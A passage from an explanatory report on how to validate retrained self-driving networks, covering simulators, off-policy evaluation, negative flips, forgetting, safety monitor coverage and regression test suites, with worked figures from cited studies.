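
Open-loop scores also do not reliably predict what happens once a network is in control. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study from NVIDIA, compared open-loop results with closed-loop simulation, in which the network's actions move the car and other road users react. The correlation was only about 0.43 for how often the car came within a second of a collision at intersections, so the open-loop score accounted for less than a fifth of the variation.

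### What the simulator has to get right

Estimating c means simulating what happens after a divergence. The simulator has to produce realistic sensor data from places the recording car never went. It also has to reproduce how the car brakes and steers, how other people react and, if the claim is about deaths, how severe each crash is.

Simulators that rebuild scenes from recorded drives work well only near the original path. *Argus* (2026) explains that AlpaSim, a simulator used for a 2026 driving challenge, confines the car to within four metres of that path on each side, about a lane's width. According to *Lao Siji* (2026), a run that leaves this corridor scores zero. That rule is sensible for a competition, but a developer needs to know whether a car that swerves five metres would crash.

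Other road users in AlpaSim repeat what they did in the recording. *Lab2Car* (2024) used the same approach with more than 2,000 scenes from Las Vegas, letting the planner drive for 27 seconds among road users who never reacted to it. This can produce false crashes, such as when the new network brakes and the recorded car behind drives into it, and can miss realistic ones, such as when a startled driver swerves into a third car. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) describes a mode of the nuPlan benchmark in which traffic reacts using a standard formula for how drivers follow the car in front, but a formula of that kind won't produce a driver who panics.

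How much these faults matter depends on d. Suppose one divergence in 10,000 ends in a death of a kind that the simulator can't produce. Those deaths would use up a tenth of the allowance for the narrow patch, but would be 10,000 times the allowance for the full retraining. To check directly that the simulator misses fewer than one death in 100 million divergences, the developer would need about 300 million real divergences. At the full retraining's rate of one per 10 miles, that means driving the new network for 3 billion miles. The narrow patch needs a simulator that is right about common outcomes, which engineers can test by staging some of the divergences on a track.

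### Reweighting the logs

Off-policy evaluation uses the logs of an old policy to estimate how well a new one would do, without a simulator. It relies on the old policy choosing partly at random. Suppose that in some situation the old policy slows down half the time and the new one would slow down 80% of the time. In importance sampling, an analyst gives the logged cases in which the car slowed a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and the others 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted average of the outcomes estimates how well the new policy would do. The weight of a whole episode is the product of the weights of all its decisions.

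Multiplying so many numbers makes the estimate very unstable. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) notes that, under some assumptions, the variance grows at least exponentially with episode length. At 30 miles an hour, a network that makes ten decisions a second makes 1,200 in a mile. Suppose both networks' steering follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, and their averages differ by a tenth of that standard deviation. Each decision then multiplies the mean square of the weight by e^0.01, or about 1.01, and a whole mile multiplies it by e^12, or about 163,000. By the usual rule of thumb, Waymo's 271 million miles would give an estimate about as precise as one from 1,700 miles driven by the new network.

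Researchers call this the curse of horizon. Some newer estimators weight each decision separately or use the frequency of each situation. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that these estimators don't always reduce the variance for episodes of finite length, and gives conditions under which they do.

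Driving networks are a particularly hard case because they usually choose almost the same path given the same input. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that when the new policy is deterministic, the variance grows exponentially with the number of decisions, even if the old policy acted at random. If the old policy chose randomly between two options ten times a second, only about one log in a million would match the new policy's choices for two seconds.

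If the old network is deterministic too, its logs don't show what happens when the car takes the new network's preferred action where the two networks differ. Every episode with a divergence therefore gets a weight of zero. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, note that importance sampling then underestimates the new policy's performance. This is safe if the analyst counts crash-free miles, since it amounts to treating every divergence as a crash, which is the divergence bound with c = 1. But the result is too weak to use, because even for the narrow patch it allows one extra death per million miles, about 90 times the human rate. If the analyst counts crashes instead, the zero weights remove every crash after a divergence from the estimate.

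### Guarantees that a policy is no worse than before

In reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from rewards, researchers have proved limits on the chance that a new policy performs worse than the old one. The algorithm from Thomas and colleagues lets the user choose a minimum performance, which could be that of the old policy, and an acceptable chance of error. It searches for a better policy using a fifth of the logged episodes and then tests a single candidate on the rest. If a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance is below the minimum, it returns no policy. Testing two candidates on the same data can double the chance of approving a bad one, and a car developer who checks several retrained networks against the same logs has the same problem.

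For rare crashes, the guarantee requires a great deal of data. Each mile scores 1 if nobody dies and 0 if somebody does. In the most favourable case, the record has no deaths and the two policies always choose alike, so every weight is 1. After m test miles, the strictest of the paper's three methods then puts the death rate below 7 ln(2/0.05) / 3m, or about 8.6/m, with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 10^−8 deaths per mile takes 860 million miles, almost three times as many as the zero-crash formula requires. If the weights have a standard deviation of just 1%, it takes more than 7 trillion miles.

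The other two methods, a t-test and a bootstrap, usually need less data. But they estimate uncertainty from the variation in the sample, and a record with equal weights and no deaths has no variation. After a hundred such miles, both would put the death rate at exactly zero. Thomas and colleagues call these methods only "semi-safe" because they rest on assumptions that are usually false. One application in their paper is digital marketing, where a mistaken approval would lose money but not kill anyone.

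Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier proved a bound that needs no importance weights. It uses the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is than the old policy's usual choice, assuming the old policy takes over again afterwards. The bound averages the new policy's advantage over the situations that the old policy visits, which shadow mode can supply. It then subtracts a penalty because the new policy will get into other situations, which shadow mode does not record.

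The penalty depends on ε, the size of the new policy's largest average advantage or disadvantage in any situation. If the new network drives in front of a train in just one situation, ε is close to its maximum, even if that situation arises only once in a billion miles. When the new policy replaces the old one completely, the penalty is 2γε/(1 − γ), where 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of decisions the calculation looks ahead. For one mile, or 1,200 decisions, and ε near 1, the penalty is about 2,400. Performance only ranges from 0 to 1, so a bound with this penalty is uninformative.

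The theorem guarantees an improvement if the new policy makes only a small, randomly chosen share of the decisions. But when the old network has a death rate of 10^−8 per mile, the average advantage can't be much more than 10^−8. The share for which Kakade and Langford guarantee an improvement is then one decision every 400 million miles, and the guaranteed reduction in the death rate is about 10^−17. They meant the bound to guide training. Thomas and colleagues tried the resulting algorithm on a toy grid world and found that it needed an impractical amount of data to make even one change.

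### Many simulations and a few real drives

Recent work on robots and cars has the more modest aim of correcting a simulator with a small number of real trials. Luo and colleagues simulate drives that also took place on the road, and use the paired results to learn how simulated outcomes relate to real ones. They then run many more simulations and use them to adjust the average of the real results. If the correlation between real and simulated results is ρ, unlimited simulation reduces the variance of the estimate to 1 − ρ² times that of the real average alone.

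In one test, Luo and colleagues estimated how close a car came to other vehicles at intersections. With 138 real drives and 781 extra simulations, they matched the precision of 807 real drives. The real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.995, but both came from the same policy, so this is weak evidence of how well the simulator would predict a different one. They suggest that logs of an earlier policy could replace the simulator, but they don't test this in any of their three experiments, and they leave methods for changing policies to future work.

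They also caution that their method estimates averages and may miss rare dangers. If a simulator reproduced nine in ten fatal crashes and produced as many false ones as it missed, its results would have a correlation of 0.9 with real outcomes. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Unlimited simulation with this simulator would reduce that to about 1.7 billion, but confirming the correlation would require many real fatal crashes by the same network.

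A less accurate simulator saves fewer real trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar approach on a robot arm that picks up objects. It saved more than a quarter of the real trials when the correlation was 0.72 and about a fifth when it was 0.59. For one set of starting positions the correlation was about zero, and simulation didn't help. The 0.59 and the zero came from the same simulator and robot, so a developer can't validate a simulator once and assume it will be equally good for every task. A retrained network would need its own paired trials.

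These methods estimate how well a single policy performs. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a paper on comparing robot policies, notes that methods for combining real and simulated trials don't address how to compare two policies. Researchers comparing two policies can use fewer trials by giving both the same tasks. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-percentage-point difference in success rate, though this number depends on how often the two policies' outcomes differ.

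The developer of a narrow patch could combine the two ideas by staging a few dozen divergences on a test track, running both networks through each, and repeating the runs in the simulator. That would show whether the simulator reproduces braking distances and near misses accurately for this change. The developer would still need the simulator to estimate deaths, because even 57 staged divergences without a serious crash would only show that c is below about 5%, and the narrow patch needs a bound of 0.1%.

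## Experiments on what retraining changes

The divergence bound depends on how often a retrained network acts differently from the old one and how often those differences end in a crash. Researchers have measured something close to this by running old and new versions of a driving network through the same simulated scenarios. These networks fail far more often than a commercial fleet does, so the rates don't apply to real cars. But the frequent failures let researchers count how many each retraining fixed and how many it introduced, which nobody can do with road deaths because they are too rare.

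### The same data with a different seed

Retraining a network from scratch on the same data produces a different network, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. A number called the seed determines both. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained one end-to-end network twelve times with different seeds and tested the results in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In dense traffic, the rate at which the car reached its destination without a collision varied by up to 42%. Starting part of the network from weights already trained on photographs reduced the variation in empty streets from 23% to 4%, but in dense traffic only to 38%.

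Two networks that differed only in their random seed also failed in different ways. One was more likely to run into the vehicle in front, while the other had fewer collisions but kept stopping when there was no hazard and often ran out of time. If the first had replaced the second in service, the old collision record would have been far too favourable for the new network.

Newer networks vary less on average. *MOVER* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained four driving models with three seeds each and ran them on 220 simulated routes. Within each model, the success rate differed between seeds by 0.9 to 2.3 percentage points. Some of the models were fine-tuned from a shared base, which probably reduced the spread. The best model completed 195, 198 and 200 routes with its three seeds. But these totals don't show whether the seeds failed on the same routes. The two that failed on 22 and 20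 routes may have failed on mostly the same ones or on 42 different ones.

The spread between seeds also depends on the test. *CLOVER* (2026) reports that scores from three seeds differed by less than 0.02 points on NAVSIM, a benchmark in which other traffic doesn't react to the car. NAVSIM scores only a few seconds of planned driving, so small differences have little time to grow.

*ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared networks scenario by scenario. When two networks had received the same updates in the same order but with different seeds, their pass/fail results differed on 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios (7% to 23%), each only 20 seconds long. These networks were planners, which take in a map and a list of objects instead of camera images. An end-to-end network must also relearn perception, so its results would probably vary at least as much.

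The simulator in that study gave identical results when the researchers repeated 2,048 tests, so the disagreements came from training. CARLA is less repeatable. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) notes that the same network can get different results there even with a fixed traffic seed. To average out randomness from both training and the simulator, *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) trained each design with three seeds and evaluated every network nine times. If a developer runs the old and new networks only once each in CARLA, some of the apparent effects of retraining will be simulator noise.

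If a developer adds railway-crossing footage and retrains the network from scratch with a new random seed, the new seed alone will change how the network handles some situations unrelated to crossings. Keeping the old seed wouldn't prevent this, because the extra footage changes the order in which training uses the other examples.

### Newly broken cases

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, a paper on image recognition, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) called a test case a negative flip if the old model got it right and the new one gets it wrong. They called the share of all test cases that flip this way the negative flip rate. In driving, engineers call a negative flip a regression.

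Yan and colleagues trained the same network twice on the same photographs. The error rates were nearly identical, at 30.24% and 30.29%, but on 6.44% of the test images the first network was right and the second was wrong. This share is called the negative flip rate. About a fifth of the second network's errors were therefore new. Replacing a network from 2012 with a much more accurate one still caused a negative flip rate of about 3%.

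They then tried to train the second network to keep the first one's successes. Ordinary distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the old one's outputs, also copies its mistakes. Their version, focal distillation, gives more weight to imitation on the training examples that the old network got right. It cut the negative flip rate to 2.35% but slightly raised the error rate. Replacing both networks with ensembles, which average the outputs of many separately trained networks, cut the negative flip rate to 1.70%. But the ensemble had about 16 times as many weights, so running it in a car would take much more computation.

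Later papers add to these methods. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports high negative flip rates when a model is retrained on a larger dataset, and proposes blending the old and new weights. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method that limits the negative flip rate, possibly to zero, but relaxes the limit into a form of distillation to make training practical. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) warns that a network trained to preserve old behaviour may learn newly added categories poorly.

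All of this evidence comes from images and text. In driving, focal distillation would penalise the new network for leaving the old one's path wherever the old one drove well, which is nearly everywhere. That should make divergences rarer. On photographs, focal distillation cut negative flips by a factor of 2.7. If it cut divergences by the same factor, a fully retrained network that diverges once every 10 miles would diverge once every 27 miles. The narrow patch in the earlier example diverges once every million miles, so focal distillation would have to work far better than it does on photographs to match it.

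Frequent small updates may be particularly prone to negative flips. *MUSCLE* (2024), a study of language models, found more negative flips when the new model was only slightly better than the old one.

*ContinualDrive* counted negative flips in driving. Li, Mao and colleagues treated two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, as releases already in service. They updated each planner in seven steps, using recordings of human driving from a different group of situations at each step. For each of four training methods, they ran the steps in two orders and repeated one order with a second seed, for twelve runs per planner. A planner passed a scenario if it caused no collision, stayed on the road in the right direction and made reasonable progress.

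| | PlanTF | Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios the original passed | 32 of 56 | 48 of 56 |
| Newly failed after all updates, total of 12 runs | 146 | 107 |
| Newly passed after all updates, total of 12 runs | 56 | 23 |
| Share of the updated planners' failures that were new | 39% | 59% |

No update sequence measurably improved average driving over the original planner, so a company that tests candidate updates would have rejected many of them. PlanTF was also a research model that failed almost half the scenarios before any updates. The results therefore don't give a value for φ, the confidence that a shipped update did no harm.

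The subset argument requires that a retrained network fail only where the old one failed. Li, Mao and colleagues tested each of the 24 updated planners in two kinds of simulated traffic. In 46 of those 48 tests, the updated planner failed at least one scenario that the original had passed, even though there were only 56 scenarios.

Averages can hide nearly all of this change. The researchers tested PlanTF on each group of situations just after training on it, and again after the last update. Over 576 such comparisons, the planner lost 116 passes and gained 117, so the average stayed almost the same even though 40% of the outcomes changed.

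Some of the harmful updates would have passed a check based on open-loop scores. In six of PlanTF's twelve runs, the updated planner's paths were closer to those of human drivers than the original's were, but all twelve updated versions scored worse than the original in closed-loop simulation.

After some updates, the researchers saw no new failures. One late update to PlanTF was tested on 48 scenarios outside the group it trained on. The planner passed 13 that it had failed before the update, and it failed none that it had passed. But the update was partly undoing damage from earlier updates, so this gain doesn't show that the planner had become better than the original.

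### Forgetting after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from the old weights, but whether that makes it safer than training from scratch depends heavily on the new data. The most harmful update in *ContinualDrive* used a group of recordings labelled "stationary in traffic". When Diffusion Planner trained on this group last, its planned paths in the six other groups ended up about 8 metres further, on average, from where the human drivers had gone. Its closed-loop score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by 0.47, to 0.32.

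The researchers froze all the original weights and trained only adapters, small modules inserted between the existing layers, which amounted to 0.61% of the network's size. This did about twice as much damage to the other groups as training every weight on the same recordings. An update that leaves 99% of the weights unchanged is therefore not necessarily minor.

The harmful group caused the damage whether it came first, fourth or last, but later updates could repair it. When the group came fourth, the fifth update largely undid the damage. Comparing only the first and last versions would have missed the problem, though a fleet would have driven on the fourth. A good result at the end of a chain of releases therefore doesn't show that every release along the way was safe.

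Replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier groups into each new round of training, gave the best protection. With 512 examples per group, it prevented almost 99% of the damage from the harmful update. After all seven updates, Diffusion Planner with replay had newly failed one scenario and newly passed two.

The planner had hardly changed by that count, but its score had fallen in 32 of the 56 scenarios and risen in only seven, mostly by small amounts. A developer using only this small test would have missed the drop on a larger set of 630 scenarios, where the planner averaged 0.820, against 0.851 for the original.

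Replay also protects mainly the kinds of situation that are in the store. Li, Mao and colleagues kept the high-speed driving group out of all updates, and its average error still rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres with replay. More than half of that rise came with the first update, before replay had begun, and may partly reflect a change in how the researchers handled the original weights. The result still points to a weakness for safety evidence, because a developer can store examples of cyclists and junctions, but deaths often happen in situations that nobody thought to store.

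*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) lists other ways to limit forgetting: distillation, methods that discourage large changes during training, and methods that set aside separate parts of the network for new tasks. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) studied forgetting in driving models built on vision-language models, which process both images and text. It proposes keeping the model's weights fixed and adapting the prompts, with different "experts" for conditions such as poor visibility or heavy traffic.

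Forgetting can also come from training for too long. *MindDrive* (2025) improved a driving model by training it in simulation. Results were best after two rounds. With further rounds, the model's success rate fell from 55% to 45%, which the paper attributes to forgetting.

More data can make a network drive worse even when it is trained from scratch and has no earlier learning to lose. Codevilla and colleagues got most of their best results with 10 hours of recorded driving rather than 50 or 100. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary a moment later, and with more data their networks became more likely to stop and never start again. An assessor therefore can't set φ high just because the new network was trained on all of the old one's data and more.

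### Replacing only the perception stage

When a chain of models has been trained together, a developer could try to limit the change by retraining the perception stage and leaving the stage that chooses actions as it was. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, tested this on an end-to-end driver in CARLA. Its perception stage turns camera and lidar data into a list of numbers with no fixed meaning for people, and its driving stage turns those numbers into actions.

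The researchers replaced the perception stage in three ways and compared several repairs: retraining the driving stage from scratch, fine-tuning it, and freezing it while inserting a small adapter to convert the new perception stage's output into the form the driving stage was trained on. One adapter was linear, and the other was a single convolutional layer with about a thousand weights. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of the route completed, followed by the driving score, which also deducts points for collisions and other violations. The original system completed 100% of the route and had a driving score of 98.6.

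| Change to perception | No repair | Retraining | Fine-tuning | Linear adapter | Convolutional adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random starting weights | 54 / 35 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 96 | 98 / 96 | 100 / 99 |
| Different sensor layout | 34 / 15 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 98 | 64 / 44 | 97 / 91 |
| Trained on real instead of simulated data | 45 / 35 | 48 / 35 | 47 / 31 | 37 / 36 | 92 / 90 |

The first row shows that a stage of such a chain can't always be replaced as simply as a traditional module. The new perception stage had the same design and training data as the old one and recognised the scene about as well. But it encoded the scene differently, and without a repair the car completed only about half the route. A pedestrian detector that outputs positions in metres doesn't have this problem, because a better detector would still output positions in metres.

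The convolutional adapter recovered nearly all of the lost performance in the first row and most of it in the other two. For the new sensor layout, training the adapter took 0.91 hours, compared with 22.18 hours for retraining. The third row is harder to interpret because retraining should have done better. One likely reason is that the adapter was trained on labelled CARLA scenes, while the retrained driving stage used features from a perception stage that had not been trained on simulator data.

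Li, Xiao and colleagues present the adapter as attractive for cars in service, where safety validation is expensive. The adapter clearly saves training time, but whether it reduces the validation needed is less certain. The frozen driving stage's safety record covers only inputs from the old perception stage, which the adapter reproduces approximately. Even with the adapter, the driving score fell by seven points under the new sensor layout.

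The tests also covered only one manoeuvre, a right turn from a side road into dense traffic, on routes of about 300 metres. The paper gives averages and doesn't count newly failed runs. In the first row, the repaired system's average almost equals the original's, but *ContinualDrive* found equal averages even though 40% of outcomes had changed. So a developer who used an adapter would still have to compare the old and new systems case by case.

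### Leaving the safety monitor unchanged

If nobody can say what retraining does to a network, a developer could try to base the safety case on something that retraining doesn't touch. Many designs include an independent safety monitor that brakes when it detects danger. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, set out the argument for relying on it. Engineers can verify a simple monitor thoroughly and measure its coverage, which is the share of dangerous situations in which it prevents a crash. Then

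crash rate = rate of dangerous situations × (1 − coverage).

This would greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a network gets into a dangerous situation less than once in 100,000 miles, and the monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000 of those situations. The crash rate is then below one per 100 million miles. By the zero-crash formula, testing that rate directly would take 300 million miles. The developer could instead support the first claim with 300,000 miles free of dangerous situations, and the second with 3,000 simulated dangerous situations in which the monitor missed none. Each claim would have 95% confidence, so both together would have at least 90%.

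After a retraining, the developer would have to repeat only the 300,000 miles, which the hypothetical fleet drives in less than a day. The evidence about the monitor would stay valid because the monitor hadn't changed. Waymo's AI-based validation layer does a similar job, but Waymo could retrain it too.

Terrosi and colleagues call this solution "illusory". The monitor's coverage depends on which dangerous situations the network gets into. If retraining removes mainly those that the monitor handles well, the remaining ones will be harder for it on average, and coverage will fall. The subset argument doesn't apply here because it requires the network to stay the same when engineers add a monitor.

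A hypothetical fleet shows how large the effect could be. In a billion miles, the old network gets into 9,900 situations with a stopped car ahead and 100 with a cyclist coming from the side. The monitor misses one in 10,000 of the stopped-car situations and 9% of the cyclist ones, so there are about 10 crashes, and the monitor's coverage of dangerous situations is 99.9%. Retraining then cuts the stopped-car situations to 990 but raises the cyclist situations to 400. Dangerous situations fall by 86%, but crashes rise to about 36. Using the old coverage figure, the developer would have predicted one or two.

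Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in CARLA. They trained an end-to-end network by reinforcement learning and saved its weights at five checkpoints. They paired each checkpoint with the same monitor, which used no machine learning. The monitor tracked objects with lidar, a sensor the network didn't use, and braked when the car came too close to something ahead.

The researchers tested each checkpoint in 2,400 scenarios, made from 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. They first let the network drive without the monitor until it crashed or arrived, then replayed the same actions and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before the crash. This shows whether the monitor could have prevented that particular crash. However, the test favours the monitor because needless braking could never cause a crash.

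The table compares the second and fifth checkpoints. Crash rates are per kilometre.

| Traffic | Network alone, checkpoint 2 → 5 | Monitor coverage, 2 → 5 | Network with monitor, 2 → 5 | Change with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 | +4% |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 | +14% |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 | +18% |
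| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 | +14% |

In normal traffic, the network alone crashed 42% less after the extra training, but the vehicle with its monitor crashed slightly more. The network had learned to avoid crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway. These fell from 0.38 to 0.17 per kilometre, while crashes that the monitor could not prevent stayed at about 0.12.

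A developer who measured coverage at checkpoint 2 and assumed it had not changed by checkpoint 5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four settings. The actual rate was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

The fall in coverage is too large and consistent to be chance, but the rise in the total crash rate is less certain. Each setting had 600 runs per checkpoint, each run could end in at most one crash, and the monitor missed at most a couple of hundred crashes in each case. With numbers that small, two equally safe vehicles would often differ by 10%. The 18% rise in one setting could therefore be partly chance, though the 13% rise over all four settings is harder to explain by chance.

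Coverage did not fall with every improvement. Between the first and second checkpoints, the network's crash rate in normal traffic nearly halved while coverage stayed at 0.76. A developer who assumed constant coverage would have been right at that stage, and might have taken the result as evidence that coverage would also stay constant at the next retraining.

Terrosi and colleagues present their experiment as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common it is in real vehicles. They used an immature simulated car because it gave them many crashes to count. Even its best checkpoint, driving alone in normal traffic, crashed about once every three and a half kilometres. They also studied only one training run, so another seed might have given a different pattern. They conclude that developers need to assess the network and monitor together after every change to the network.

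The old evidence about the monitor still has some value, because an unchanged monitor will respond as it did before to the same stopped car at the same speed and distance. The developer could therefore keep a separate coverage figure for each kind of danger and weight each figure by how often the new network gets into that kind of danger. In the made-up example, this would give the correct answer of 36 crashes, as long as the new network's cyclist situations were no harder for the monitor than the old one's.

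The developer would still have to measure the new frequencies, but dangerous situations are more common than crashes. In 18 million miles, the old network would get into about two dangerous situations with cyclists and the new one about seven, while each would be expected to have fewer than one crash. Six weeks of driving could therefore give some warning of the change. This would work only if the logs record each danger correctly, including those the monitor missed, and if engineers had made cyclists from the side a separate category before retraining made these situations more common.

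## Regression test suites and simulation before release

Before releasing a retrained network to customers, its developer can test it in simulation on dangers that earlier releases met. A regression test suite is a stored set of scenarios that every candidate release must run through before it ships. If one release crashes at a railway crossing, the developer can turn that crash into a test for all later releases. The suite therefore preserves experience from earlier releases as tests rather than as a record of miles driven.

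### How developers build a suite

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo assembled more than 13,000 scenarios before it began driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. All are sudden conflicts that another road user starts, such as a driver running a red light. Almost half involve a pedestrian or cyclist.

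The engineers first listed combinations of road users, road layouts and manoeuvres, and removed those that could not occur in the service area or could not lead to a conflict. They checked the list against official crash databases. They took realistic speeds and accelerations from videos of human crashes and near misses, some from dashboard cameras.

They then acted out most of the scenarios on a closed track and recorded the sensor data. They could shift another road user's position or speed in a recording to turn a safe pass into a near-collision in simulation, and to make many variants of one event. They generated sensor data artificially for situations too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as conflicts at high speed or with light-rail trains.

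For the new cities, Waymo also needed scenarios that its earlier suite for suburban Chandler lacked. Groups of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco, so the engineers added pedestrians who suddenly step out of a crowd. They also added a pedestrian who jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

A developer whose car failed to stop at a railway crossing could do the same. The recording of the failure would be the first test. Variants would change the train's speed, the lighting and the traffic ahead, and artificial scenarios could add rare hazards such as a broken warning signal.

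### From simulation to a release decision

The driving network has to control the simulated car during these tests. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes how this works with a world model, a network trained to generate what the cameras would see next. The simulation starts from a recording made shortly before the event, so that the driving network has time to react. At each step, the driving network plans a path from the camera images, the simulator moves the car, and the world model generates the next images.

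Open-loop scores cannot replace closed-loop tests of a retrained network. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compared a released driving policy with two versions of it that had been trained further. On most events where the outcomes differed, the open-loop scores for the planned paths did not indicate which policy did better in closed loop.

Waymo counts simulated collisions and estimates which ones would cause serious injury. It compares both counts with those of a simulated human driver who is sober and always watching the road. A release has to do at least as well as the simulated human in each of 35 groups of scenarios, so good results with other cars can't make up for bad results with cyclists.

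Engineers also compare each candidate with the previous release. Kusano and colleagues describe a candidate that had more collisions than its predecessor in one group of pedestrian crossings. The old release had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. The engineers judged the new behaviour more cautious and made no changes, since the candidate still met the standard. A rule against any increase in collisions would have blocked the candidate. Human reviewers can avoid such mistakes, but they can also excuse a real regression.

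The suite is only part of the release decision. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo uses, including predicted collision rates and compliance with traffic rules. A committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. None of the criteria has formal priority, although a single event has sometimes been enough to block a release.

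### Why every test has to run again

Engineers who change conventional software can often skip most of its tests. A tool records which functions each test executes, and the engineers rerun only the tests that execute a changed function. In an end-to-end network, every scenario uses largely the same weights, so this method would select every test after retraining.

Running the whole suite takes time. In 2022 Waymo allowed several weeks for the evaluation, which would take up much of a six-week release cycle. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with the tests that the old version passed most narrowly. Its method, CRISP, measures the margin of each pass before the update. For example, if a car must stay at least 20 metres behind the vehicle in front and its smallest gap was 25 metres, the margin is 5 metres.

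CRISP, a method for ordering tests, was tried on 224 simulated tests of cruise control and lane keeping, which took 59 hours to run in full. Across five updates, the failing tests came 26th on average in CRISP's order, 37th with an existing method that looks for abrupt jumps in the car's signals, and 57th in random order.

Running the tests in a good order helps a developer reject a bad candidate sooner, but it doesn't speed up approval, because the developer must run every test to confirm that none fails. The updates in the study were crude. One limited the cruise control to a tenth of its braking force, and each update caused between 8% and 36% of the relevant tests to fail. If a retrained network newly failed 40 of 10,000 scenarios, a developer running them in random order would need about 244 tests on average to find the first failure, so a good order could save more time than it did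 in the study.

Ordering regression tests by their old margins works only if those margins predict the new failures. Bombarda and colleagues found that they predict less well when an update changes behaviour strongly. After an update that altered the following distance and the maximum braking, CRISP took nine tests to find a failure, while random order took about three. Retraining may be just as disruptive, since a network can fail a scenario that its predecessor passed comfortably.

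CRISP can also skip tests. When seven vehicle models had similar margins in the same scenario, it tested only the one with the smallest margin and assumed the others would have the same result. At its most aggressive setting, it cut running time by 26% to 30% but missed 68% of the failing tests after one lane-keeping update. For a retrained network, using the margins only to order the tests would be safer.

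*The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics* (2026) describes other methods that order driving tests by road shape, variety, probability of collision or the resources needed to run them. Like CRISP's margins, these criteria don't show what a particular retraining changed. Replaying logs through the old and new networks could show this by finding where their outputs differ.

### What 10,000 passes prove

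If a retrained network passes all 10,000 scenarios in a suite, its failure probability is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, by the zero-crash formula with scenarios in place of miles. But this bound holds only for scenarios drawn in the same proportions as the suite, which engineers choose to include plenty of hard cases. Kusano and colleagues don't assign frequencies to their scenarios or try to estimate a crash rate from them.

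A crash rate per mile requires an exposure weight for each type of scenario, which is the number of times a car meets it per mile. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, give the basic formula, which multiplies each type's failure probability by its share of driving and adds up the results. If e is the number of encounters per mile and θ the chance of a crash in one encounter, then

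crash rate per mile = e₁θ₁ + e₂θ₂ + … .

If the network passes all n₁ tests of type 1, all n₂ tests of type 2 and so on, the 95% upper bound on this sum is three times the largest value of e/n. In the worst case, all the risk is in the type with the fewest tests relative to its frequency. The frequencies in the table are made up.

| Scenario type | Encounters | Tests, all passed | Upper bound on crashes per 100 million miles |
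|---|---|---|---|
| Car pulls out of a driveway | One per 100 miles | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a van | One per 1,000 miles | 5,000 | 60 |
| Driver runs a red light | One per 10,000 miles | 4,000 | 7.5 |

Even after 10,000 passed tests, the bound for the three types together is 3,000 crashes per 100 million miles, or 16 times the human rate of police-reported crashes. Dividing the same tests in proportion to how often the car encounters each type would lower the bound to 333. Lowering it to the human death rate would take about 3 million scenarios without a death. That is far fewer than the 275 million miles of road driving needed to support the same claim, because the suite skips the uneventful driving between hazards.

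But skipping those miles assumes that the network drives them safely, which retraining puts in doubt. Kusano and colleagues saw little need to test many scenarios in which their simulated human easily avoids a collision, since Waymo looks for unexpected failures in other ways, such as running new software on large amounts of recorded driving. The calculation also assumes that the variants of each type are as hard as real encounters. If engineers favour hard variants, they need a second set of weights to correct for that.

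Zhao and colleagues argue that scenario-based testing lacks a statistical foundation. Developers have no sound rule for when to stop testing, and they can't tell how much risk remains after covering every item on a checklist. They also don't know how errors in the simulator affect the estimate, or whether scenario tests improve safety more than the same effort spent on ordinary driving.

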